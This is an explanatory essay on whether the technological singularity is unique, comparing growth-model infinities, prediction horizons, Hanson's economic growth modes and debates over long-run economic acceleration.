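2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

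After four years, the computers are infinitely fast. This satisfies both conditions, and the arithmetic is right, but the chip industry would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips for each doubling. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth takes two minutes. A second series also could not follow this one, because every numbered round takes place before the four years are up and there is no last round from which another series could begin.

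Chan and colleagues estimate doubling time, which is easy to confuse with generation time. In their estimate, each doubling takes about a quarter less time than the one before. Doublings can shorten because the rounds speed up or because each round achieves more, but only faster rounds can lead to a singularity. They note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Li and colleagues added a fixed delay of this kind to the same growth model and proved that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a three-month delay, A would still grow so fast that the number of digits needed to write it down would eventually double about every six months.

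That proof does not cover a system that can also improve itself instantly. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it. Ord expects loops like this to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, so he treats super-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal case. Other limits might stop the growth earlier.

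This reasoning seems hard to refute for anything that people or machines have to build and test. It suggests that no intelligence explosion will contain a true mathematical singularity, however many explosions there are. It does not make an intelligence explosion unlikely, since growth can be rapid and escalating without becoming infinite.

We can't tell from a rising growth rate whether a curve will reach infinity in a finite time. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, that pattern could continue forever without the measure ever becoming infinite. No finite run of measurements can settle whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on what happens at every later stage of the process.

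### What an infinite value means

The astrophysicist Piet Hut thinks that we should never take such infinities literally. Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, gives the example of early models of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus like planets around the sun. Calculations showed that an electron would lose energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, and that the attraction between the two would then be infinitely strong. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the next few decades they replaced it with quantum theory. Hut holds that whenever a prediction leads to division by zero, new laws will set in, and that this applies to predictions of a technological singularity too.

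His own example, a warning against extending the exponential growth of computing too far, is a poor one because an exponential curve has no singularity and never involves dividing by zero. His rule fits the hyperbola much better, since A₀/(1 − kA₀t) becomes infinite when its denominator reaches zero. It also fits the model of cities, where the old constants must have stopped applying by the time of each predicted infinity. Ord largely agrees and doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite.

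But he also describes an infinity that could happen without any law breaking down. Engineers often measure a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of its tasks, and its developers reduce this by one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises in a straight line, from 90 percent to 100 percent in ten months. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinite after ten. The formula is 10/(1 − t/10), which is the same kind of hyperbola as before. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it isn't paradoxical, and the system would go on getting everything right in the eleventh month.

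Ord compares this with a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole has an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity is a coordinate singularity, meaning that it comes from the choice of coordinates and disappears in others. The infinity at the centre remains in all coordinates, and Ord calls it an essential singularity, a term that has a different meaning in complex analysis. The same black hole therefore has two singularities in Schwarzschild's coordinates and one in better coordinates.

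If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, and both give the same count. The choice of measure matters when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't, as with reliability and the time between failures.

A growth curve can also run to infinity because it measures something too narrow. Software might become more and more efficient until an AI system had, in effect, unlimited computing power, but Ord argues that the system still might not be good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with answers that a computer can check, and unlimited computing power might not help where there is no clear way to grade an answer. In that case, efficiency would have reached a singularity without a broader measure of intelligence doing so.

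He makes the same argument about the time horizon, a popular measure from the AI evaluator METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system never failed at the kinds of tasks in the test, however long they were. The system might still lack creativity or be unable to learn continually from experience.

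If a singularity is any point at which a quantity such as the average time between failures becomes infinite, there can be any number of them. A system that became perfect at translation one year and at bookkeeping the next would reach two. If its developers then gave it harder documents to translate, it would start making mistakes again, the time between failures would become finite, and a third singularity could follow. AI would also not be the first technology to reach one. Vaccination did so in the late 1970s, when it wiped out smallpox and the average time between natural cases became infinite.

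## When the future becomes unpredictable

In 1998 Vinge wrote that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion of infinity. He wanted it to convey, among other things, a "prediction horizon", a point beyond which people living earlier cannot foresee events. His 1993 essay cites science fiction writers as evidence that this point was getting closer. They could once set posthuman civilisations millions of years in the future. Vinge thought that by 1993 they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie behind it.

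A prediction horizon depends on who is predicting and when, whereas a growth curve's vertical asymptote doesn't depend on the observer. Similarly, each ship at sea has its own horizon, which moves with the ship. So we can't say how many prediction horizons there are without specifying the observers and times.

Some horizons would still be easier to count than others. Suppose people can normally foresee the broad course of events thirty years ahead. The table compares a world where this is always true with one where something happens in year 40 that nobody beforehand can see past.

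| Year of the forecast | Last foreseeable year, no wall | Last foreseeable year, wall at year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 50 | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 80 | 80 |

Without a wall, the horizon moves forward with the observer and no date is special. A wall at year 40 stops the horizon there for everyone from year 10 until the wall, so people in year 39 can see only one year ahead. People who live after the wall can see thirty years ahead again if they understand their new world. Walls can be counted, and nothing in the example rules out another one at year 100.

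### The argument for later horizons

The blog post *Relativizing the Singularity* argues that whoever comes after a technological singularity will look forward to others. Its reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. A singularity is a point beyond which people living earlier cannot foresee events.
2. What people can foresee depends on what they know and when they live.
3. Someone will be living after the next singularity.
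4. Their world will seem ordinary to them, but there will be a limit to what they can foresee.
5. Something beyond that limit will change their world as much as the singularity changed ours.
6. They will therefore have a singularity of their own ahead of them.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. The post treats step 3 as a condition, and assumes successors whom we would recognise as part of our own history. But the argument only requires successors that form expectations about the future, and these could be machines that had wiped out humanity.

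The post supports steps 4 and 5 with the history of science. Newton's admirers treated him almost as a god, and scientists of the late nineteenth century were overwhelmed by how much they had discovered. Einstein, Bohr and Gödel came afterward. Scientists now regard revolutions as a normal part of their work, and the post predicts that our successors will regard singularities the same way.

Step 5 is the weak one. The post describes our descendants remembering when they first reached 80 percent of the speed of light, confirmed that other universes exist, and met an older and more powerful civilisation. These events would be momentous, but they aren't beyond our foresight, since the post already lists them. Quantum mechanics is a better example, because nobody in 1850 could have foreseen it. Even so, a series of such surprises might only mean that the horizon keeps moving forward. The argument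 makes it likely that later observers will have horizons, as long as there is something left to discover, but it doesn't show that they will run into walls.

### Kelly's travelling mirage

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, took the idea further in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), where he called the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". He argued that an exponential curve always seems to shoot upwards just before the present. If something doubles every ten years, the last ten years account for half the height of the chart, whether the chart ends in 1800 or 3006. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart and concluded that the singularity was imminent.

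Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential curve looks the same at every point but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth from 10 million to 20 million looked the same on a chart but had far greater consequences.

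Kelly's argument also works only for exponential growth, because the asymptote of a hyperbola stays at the same date no matter when someone draws the chart. A steep curve can still be predictable. Exponential growth is among the easiest kinds to forecast, since anyone who knows the doubling time can extend the curve for as long as the growth lasts.

His other argument, which has more to do with prediction, is that people living through a great transition can recognize it only in retrospect. He wrote that language was "a singularity of sorts", and so was writing, but the people who acquired them noticed only gradual change. He imagines a caveman 100,000 years ago announcing that he and his companions are talking, and the others ignoring the remark.

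A change can be impossible to predict beforehand and still be gradual for the people making it. People before writing could not have pictured a library, those who developed writing added one sign at a time, and historians can look back and see a great divide. Kelly says that the singularity is a continuum and that every point on an exponential curve is one, which makes the idea "meaningless". On his view, the prediction horizon moves continuously, so the past cannot be divided into a number of separate singularities.

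Kurzweil agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. He compared it to a black hole's event horizon, which is difficult to see past, although people can still reason about what lies beyond. The blog post *The event horizon is near* adds that the horizon's apparent location depends on the observer. Someone at a fixed position outside places the horizon at a definite spot, but to someone falling in, it always appears to be further down.

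### Inside and outside the explosion

Observers who live at the same time can also have different horizons. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of software minds, such as simulated copies of human brains, running on computers that keep getting faster. He called the software minds insiders and the ordinary humans watching them outsiders.

Suppose the extra computing power speeds up the whole simulated world equally. A simulated clock then runs a thousand times as fast, but so do the thoughts of anyone looking at it. A year of research still feels like a year to the insiders, so they notice only ordinary progress. If they could see the outside world, it would appear to slow down. If the computing power went into adding more insiders instead, no individual would think any faster. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent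 than an ant, but its members would not experience an explosion in their own intelligence.

The outsiders would see events speed up until they were too fast to follow. For a while they could record the simulated society and study it in slow motion, falling further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse physical properties. Hutter doubts that they would still connect these measurements with intelligence. One of his arguments, from information theory, is that an advanced society has good reason to compress its information by removing every repeated pattern, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise.

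All this assumes that the computers become more efficient without taking up more matter. If they spread instead, the outsiders would have to compete with them for resources and might not survive to observe anything.

Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. He gives no direct answer, but concludes that an explosion "might be unobservable" and that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

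The number of singularities depends on what "singularity" means. If it means a loop of self-improvement, all that matters is whether the loop ran, regardless of what anyone experienced. If it means a prediction horizon, the same events can be a singularity for outsiders, who can no longer foresee what the software society will do, but not for insiders, who go on planning their next year as before.

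Hutter calls this case extreme, and minds differ in more than speed. Vinge called a faster humanlike mind "weak superhumanity" and doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed through a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. In a 1998 message, he wrote that sped-up copies of people would not become much greater within themselves, though to the outside world they would be a form of superhumanity. A horizon that comes from speed alone might also be temporary. Hutter notes that if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, outsiders could replay their recordings slowly and understand what had happened, as long as their equipment could keep up.

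### Szabo's objection and Vinge's cause

The computer scientist Nick Szabo has objected that unpredictability is too common to define a singularity. Nobody can reliably forecast the stock market, so under this definition it would be a continuous singularity. If each trading day on which investors cannot foresee the next day's prices counted separately, New York alone would have about 250 singularities a year. Most aspects of the weather and many quantum events would also qualify.

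One possible reply is that markets and weather are unpredictable only in detail, whereas after a singularity even the range of possible outcomes would be unknown. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but can give the odds and rule out a temperature of 100°C. This reply answers Szabo's example of the stock market, but not his others. He suggested that few people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read, and few in the early 1950s foresaw life after the sexual revolution. These people failed to foresee a whole way of life, so by this standard there would still be many singularities.

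A better reply is that Vinge meant the unpredictability that would follow superhuman intelligence, not unpredictability in general. In an interview quoted by Elon University, he called his vision "very narrow", and in 1998 he reduced it to the claims that technology will plausibly create superhuman intelligence and that progress will then be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Stock prices, mass literacy and the sexual revolution were all the work of human minds, so this narrower meaning excludes every one of Szabo's unwanted singularities.

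The second claim is weaker than the talk of a wall suggests. Vinge softened it in an exchange organised by the economist Robin Hanson and published as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Several of the thirteen commenters rejected the idea that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He even thought that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath.

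Vinge later returned to stronger language. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, compared his own speculation about software after the singularity to a tadpole's thoughts on managing wetlands. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, wrote that later events are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". The choice between unimaginable and less understandable affects how many singularities one would count. Being unimaginable suggests a definite boundary, whereas being less understandable is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much less understandable events must be to count as a singularity.

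### A mind greater still

If the definition of the singularity also includes its cause, the arrival of greater minds, then whether it is unique depends on which minds these are compared with. If the singularity is the first arrival of minds greater than *human* minds, there can be only one on Earth, because a fixed threshold can be crossed for the first time only once.

If we call it a singularity because lesser minds cannot foresee what greater ones will do, the same limit applies to minds other than ours. The first superhuman machine might itself face a machine as far beyond it as it is beyond us. *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by Damien Broderick, quotes Vinge asking what people would build five months after the first such machine, and "what does it build five months after that?" In his 1998 replies, Vinge also imagined "one or two phases beyond this", though he called the conjecture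 frail and indefensible.

A defender of uniqueness would need to explain why the first machine's position differs from ours. Hanson's argument that a general intelligence should be able to understand its superiors in outline applies to people as well as machines, so if it removes the second horizon, it also removes the first.

An upper limit on intelligence would be more helpful for working out how many horizons are possible. In noughts and crosses, nobody can play better than someone who always makes the best move. Hutter describes a measure of general intelligence that runs from 0 to 1, on which a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No real computer could run AIXI, but machines could get closer and closer to it. Suppose, for illustration, that humans score 0.1 and that a mind can't predict another that scores at least 0.3 higher. There could then be a horizon between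 0.1 and 0.4 and another between 0.4 and 0.7, but a third would require a perfect score. If humans scored 0.5, there could be only one. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the top but says he can't rule it out. He also warns that near the top, a tiny advantage on this scale might decide who survives, in which case equal differences in score would not matter equally.

Predictability also depends on the size of each step. A machine that designed a successor 1 percent more capable than itself could probably foresee much of what that successor would do. After 500 such steps, the latest machine would be about 145 times as capable as the first, but the machines would not necessarily have met a wall along the way. Each would have been able to predict several steps ahead, and its successors could have predicted the steps after those. A wall would appear only if one step were so large that no earlier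 machine could predict what came after it.

For people whose own abilities stayed the same, however, the machines would become unpredictable somewhere in those 500 steps, and further steps would make them even harder to predict. The future could become unpredictable to these people a second time only if it had first become predictable again, perhaps because the machines had settled into a pattern that people could follow. Otherwise, they would face only one singularity, however many the machines faced.

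## Whether economic history already contains several singularities

Robin Hanson defines a singularity as a sudden switch to a much faster rate of economic growth. Such a switch requires no infinite value or superhuman mind, so it could already have happened, and Hanson thinks it has, at least twice. He divides history into growth modes, eras when the economy doubles at a roughly fixed interval. He described these modes for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008.

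| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson's figures for the hunting era track population, which rose from about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago to about 4 million people when farming began. He can use population as a stand-in for output because most people lived near subsistence until recently, so extra production supported more people and made hardly anyone richer.

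A change counts as a singularity in this sense if growth was steady beforehand, then settled at a rate dozens or hundreds of times higher, and if the transition took much less time than the old economy took to double. The transition to farming took a few thousand years, compared with an earlier doubling time of 250,000 years, and the transition to industry took a few centuries, compared with 900 years. Hanson excludes fire, writing, computers and plastics because none of them changed the basic growth rate. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and he could find little trace of any particular technology in the figures.

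By this rule, he wrote, the next singularity would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth". It would be the fifth if we count two much older and more speculative transitions from before there was a human economy. In an earlier paper, he mentions at least three past transitions. In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he mentions five, although the five eras he lists have only four boundaries between them. Every version of his list includes farming and industry.

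### Fitting growth modes to two million years

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits a combination of exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long.

The simplest way to combine growth modes is to add them. Suppose that one part of an economy doubles every 900 years, and another part, a thousandth of the size, doubles every 15. At first the small part adds almost nothing to total growth. But ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, so it catches up after roughly 150 years, and most of the change in the overall growth rate happens within about a century. Each part grows at a constant rate throughout, so the total can switch suddenly from slow to fast growth without a sudden cause. The new mode may also exist long before anyone can see it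 in the total. Hanson suggests that science may have been the early form of the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

A sum of four exponentials fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But one of the four doubles every 58 years, dominates from 1730 to 1903, and matches no obvious era. It seems to appear only because the transition to industry was slower than a simple sum of exponentials allows.

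Hanson preferred a version with three modes and a more flexible way of combining them:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how sharp the switch is. If a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. Higher values give a sharper switch, and as a approaches zero the switch becomes infinitely slow. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry, a = 0.094, which means the change was very gradual. This may be because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farms.

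This version has as many adjustable numbers as the four-term sum and fits only slightly better, with an average error of 1.7 percent. Its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years and does not overtake the old mode until 2020, which oddly means that much of the twentieth century's non-farming economy has to count as "old".

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The four-term sum gave a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version gave a 22-fold increase, mainly because it dated the arrival of the industrial mode to about 2060.

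The 2020 date can also be tested against recent growth. When x and y are equal, the formula makes the economy's growth rate the average of the two modes' rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years around 2020, and speeding up. According to an essay by David Roodman for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the latest doubling of world output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Including De Long's allowance for better and more varied goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year from 1800 onwards, shortens this only to about 16 years. That fits the preferred version poorly, though it is close to the 15 years of the simpler one.

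Hanson's oldest population figures are his weakest data. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traced their sources. The figure for two million years ago rests on genetic evidence about the size of the group from which modern people descend, so it may leave out other humans alive at the time. The next figure, half a million people in about 750,000 BC, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss that multiplied an inhabited area by a population density. Roodman redid the multiplication and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss about the discrepancy, Weiss readily assumed that there was a mistake. The error might be in the density rather than the total. But if there really were 9.65 million people, there were more humans then than when farming began, and the data no longer show steady growth during the hunting era.

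### When the next switch is due

Hanson forecast the next switch by treating each past era as a sample and assuming that the switch would resemble earlier ones. His predicted dates depend on the version of the model and on what he expected to repeat.

| Version | What repeats | Dates based on human eras | Date based on brain growth in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-term sum | Total growth in output that a mode brings | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
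| Three modes | Total growth in output that a mode brings | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Three modes | Doublings of the mode itself while it dominates | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had passed when he revised the paper, and the next is 2032. As of 2026 the forecast has not failed, but only because none of its dates fell between the revision and now. The 2008 article gives a similarly wide choice, with the switch either "already overdue" or likely by around 2075. Industry has had nearly one more doubling since 2008.

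Hanson's other forecasts vary just as much. In June 1998, his message *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) put the switch within about the next 50 years. That same month, his essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) used a different model and put it about 150 years away.

He was more confident about speed. The IEEE Spectrum article says that after a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, an economy that now doubles every 15 years would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". That range is too short, because 15 years divided by 60 is three months and divided by 250 is about three weeks. The range fits the 6.3-year doubling time of his preferred model much better, but growth since then has not matched that figure well.

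A switch would be hard to miss. Hanson estimated that if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. In the two years after that, it might grow a millionfold. Nothing like this has happened so far.

In 2008 he thought the most likely cause was whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a detailed simulation of it. The AI systems of 2026 were instead trained on large amounts of data, but this matters little to his economic argument, which depends only on machines being able to do most mental work about as well as people. Around two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so he reasoned that a cheap substitute for workers would affect the whole economy, while a breakthrough in farming or energy would affect only a small part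 of it.

*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* describes the mechanism. Factories can often double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks or months, but the extra capital is of little use without more workers, who take decades to raise. If factories could make workers too, output would grow as fast as capital does. Economists call this an AK model, because output is a constant, A, multiplied by capital, K.

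The next singularity in Hanson's sense could therefore happen without an intelligence explosion, because machines would have to replace people but wouldn't have to design better machines. In his post, Hanson is sceptical about self-improvement in particular. If thousands of factors affect growth, there are millions of possible feedback loops between them, and perhaps five have ever caused a jump. That is a good reason to doubt a loop picked at random, but less so one supported by specific arguments, and Hanson accepts that strong arguments of that kind could single a loop out.

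### One long acceleration

Other economists see no separate modes in the same history. In their view, the growth rate has risen all along because the economy has become larger. Michael Kremer put forward the best-known version in 1993. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and so a larger population grows faster. In symbols, for a population or economy of size y:

growth rate = s × y^B

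This is the earlier equation for growth to infinity, with r = 1 + B, so the curve reaches infinity whenever B is above zero. Kremer's estimates of B for world population were slightly above 1, so the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of people.

Roodman built a version of this model for world output that includes random shocks at every moment. Each shock affects all later growth, as an early plague or a late invention of the wheel could. He fitted the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman posted the paper to a preprint server in May 2026, but the text is from June 2020.

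He does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either surge or collapse. In one simulation in his paper, growth uses up natural resources and output falls to zero just as it seems about to explode.

If the continuous view is right, history contains no singularities in Hanson's sense. On a graph with suitable axes, Roodman's data lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small deviations from it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that annual growth in these data first passed 0.03 percent in 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second took about 500.

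The model fits much less well in detail. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than it predicts, and since 1960 output has fallen further and further below its predictions. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, the figure for 1820 had a p value of about 0.1, meaning that a result that extreme would occur about one time in ten if the model were correct. One such result is weak evidence against the model, but the errors come in long runs, which independent random shocks should not produce.

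The slowdown also keeps pushing the forecast later. With data up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years. With De Long's figures in place of Roodman's, the median date from data up to 2000 was 2022.

Davidson attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates. Until about 1880, more output led to more people, whose ideas raised output further. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the loop, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2 percent a year. AI systems that could replace workers and researchers might restore the loop, because more output would pay for more AI systems. If he is right, the long acceleration ended more than a century ago, and an AI boom would be a second acceleration.

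When the model starts a million years ago, with the tiny economy of that time, it gives a 97.8 percent chance that growth never takes off. Growth took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman suggests that the same constants may not suit the periods before and after language evolved, which is partly why he prefers to start in 10,000 BC. Even the leading model of continuous growth may therefore need one break in the past.

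### How little the data can settle

The dispute is about growth rates in periods with no contemporary measurements. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reported that, as far as he could tell, all of Kremer's population figures between 10,000 BC and 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition fits the evidence at least as well as a longer trend does.

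In an exchange with Garfinkel, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used a simple calculation to show how fragile the evidence that growth sped up is. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the guess for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise over the earlier period, which is believable without a speed-up.

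Garfinkel also estimated B from the population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This includes zero, so the data are compatible with steady exponential growth. But Roodman's estimate for population is about half of Kremer's estimate of 1, which puts it near the top of the same range. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the important question is whether B is above zero, not whether it is 1. The figures from before 1700 are too poor to answer that question.

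Archaeology offers some independent evidence. Researchers collect radiocarbon dates for ancient remains from a region and infer that periods with many dated remains had many people. Garfinkel found that these studies often show a burst of growth in a particular millennium, at different times in different regions, and that the researchers usually link it to the start of intensive farming there. If they are right, there was no single agricultural revolution. Counting by region would give several singularities in Hanson's sense, which the world total would blend into one slow rise.

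Christiano doubted that these records can support such strong conclusions. People who take up farming also change what they build and leave behind, so the number of remains might rise faster than the number of people. He also suspected that researchers sometimes date the start of "intensive" farming by the surge it is supposed to explain. Garfinkel conceded that this was possible, and estimated about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for settling the dispute.

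Christiano bases his main argument for continuity on the period since about 1500, which has the best records, rather than on ancient data. A model with three fixed growth rates fits these records badly because they show growth speeding up over several centuries. Such a model also has more adjustable parameters than a simpler rival, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He thinks people take it seriously mainly because they already see history as a series of revolutions. He allows that farming might be a real break, since crops and livestock can be multiplied in a way that foraged food cannot. He also counts the slow growth of recent decades as evidence against his own view.

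Garfinkel answers that growth worked differently in each era. Hunter-gatherers who kept moving could hardly accumulate capital, while farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep draught animals. Industrial economies have fossil fuels and organised research. He also thinks the rise in population after 1500 owes a lot to a historical accident, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, and so is poor evidence for any general law of growth. Among the alternatives to continuous acceleration, he favours a less regular pattern than Hanson's series of exponentials. He suspects that growth within each era was uneven, with a rough ceiling on its rate.

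Neither side claims to have settled the question. Garfinkel considers the two readings about equally plausible, and Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes, though he knows of no simple theory that would explain them. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration.

The Industrial Revolution is the strongest candidate for a singularity in Hanson's sense, since everyone in the dispute agrees that growth became much faster around that time. They disagree about whether growth was already accelerating before then. The shift to farming is a weaker candidate because estimates of earlier growth rates are mostly guesswork, and there may have been several local shifts instead of one.

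### How many switches can become one singularity

The two readings of the past differ less when extended into the future. Roodman pointed out that applying Hanson's reasoning to a succession of further revolutions would lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hanson had himself mentioned an infinite series of ever faster growth modes, but thought it unreasonable to expect one.

Suppose, in round numbers, that every growth mode lasts for ten doublings and is 100 times faster than the one before. The industrial economy doubles every 15 years, so the next mode would double every 0.15 years, or about 55 days, and would last a year and a half.

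| Mode after industry | Doubling time | How long it lasts | Output at its end, compared with the next switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 days | 1.5 years | About a thousand times |
| Second | 13 hours | 5.5 days | About a million times |
| Third | 8 minutes | 79 minutes | About a billion times |
| Fourth | 5 seconds | 47 seconds | About a trillion times |

Each mode lasts a hundredth as long as the one before it, so the total is

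1.5 + 0.015 + 0.00015 + … = 1.5/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.515 years

However many later modes there are, they all end about 18 months after the next switch. Output rises about a thousandfold in each, so infinitely many singularities in Hanson's sense would push output past every finite level by that date, which is one singularity in the mathematical sense.

Even if each mode were only twice as fast as the last, their lengths would still add up to a finite total, as in Solomonoff's example of computers that keep doubling in speed.

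The example is also close to Roodman's curve. Its growth rate rises 100-fold each time output rises 1,024-fold, so a smooth curve through those steps has B = log 100/log 1,024, or about 0.66, compared with his estimate of 0.55. Someone who expects separate revolutions to keep coming at this pace is therefore forecasting much the same future as someone who believes in one long acceleration.

Generation times would keep real economies from following the table very far. If no economy can double in less than a day, only the first mode in the table is possible, and there is one more switch to come. A limit of an hour allows two switches, and a limit of one second allows only four. Because each switch shortens the doubling time by a factor of 100, even a huge disagreement about how fast an economy could grow makes little difference to the number of singularities still to come.

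Hanson reached a similar conclusion from more conservative assumptions. Even if the economy doubled only every two years in the next growth mode, and that mode lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would be over in 40 years. He thought growth would then run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

### What two or three cases can support

Two or three past cases are too few to support a precise forecast of the next doubling time. Hanson called his forecast "remarkably precise" because his preferred model gave values of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He assumes that the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If so, and if only farming and industry count as past cases, the next speed-up has a one in three chance of falling between 60 and 250 times, because each of the three speed-ups is equally likely to be the middle one in size. The chance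 of staying within the past range rises to one in two with three past cases and three in five with four. The real chances may be lower, since the assumption could be wrong.

The claim that a switch is overdue has the same weakness. Hunting lasted nine doublings, farming seven, and industry has had about eleven. But if all three lengths come from the same distribution, the latest era will be the longest one time in three. Once it has outlasted the other two, their lengths are little help in predicting how much longer it might last. Hanson is more careful in another version of his paper's abstract, where he says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

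The past is more useful for showing what we shouldn't rule out. Davidson describes a survey in which every expert gave at least a 90 percent chance that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, on average, until 2100. They saw only twentieth-century growth figures before answering, and on average they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Davidson thinks the steady growth of the last 150 years is the better guide to the near future, but he gives the longer record more weight for later dates. He concludes from the record alone that growth has risen sharply before, that nobody fully understands why, and that it could do so again.

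The Industrial Revolution alone is enough for that conclusion. How much human work machines can take over is much better evidence about when the next switch will happen than how many times the population doubled in the Stone Age.

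## Whether evolution and culture had earlier intelligence explosions

Farming and industry sped up economic growth, but an intelligence explosion has to speed up the growth of intelligence, so any earlier ones should appear in the history of minds. Vinge's favourite precedent was the rise of humans. In his 1993 essay he wrote that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a later article in which he called the rise of humans "the most recent event of the magnitude of the technological singularity".

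He used the comparison to argue that the next such event might take only hours. The comparison is poor evidence for that because, although early humans changed their surroundings much faster than other animals, more than two million years passed between the first stone tools and the first farms.

### Two lists of earlier cases

DaSilva's essay *The Singularities*, on the blogging site Steemit, turns Vinge's comparison into a count. DaSilva takes a singularity to be an event after which things that would have needed an immense time become likely to happen soon. Three past events qualify:

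- the Big Bang, before which there was no time at all;
- the start of cumulative selection, when evolution began to build on its earlier results;
- the arrival of human culture and technology.

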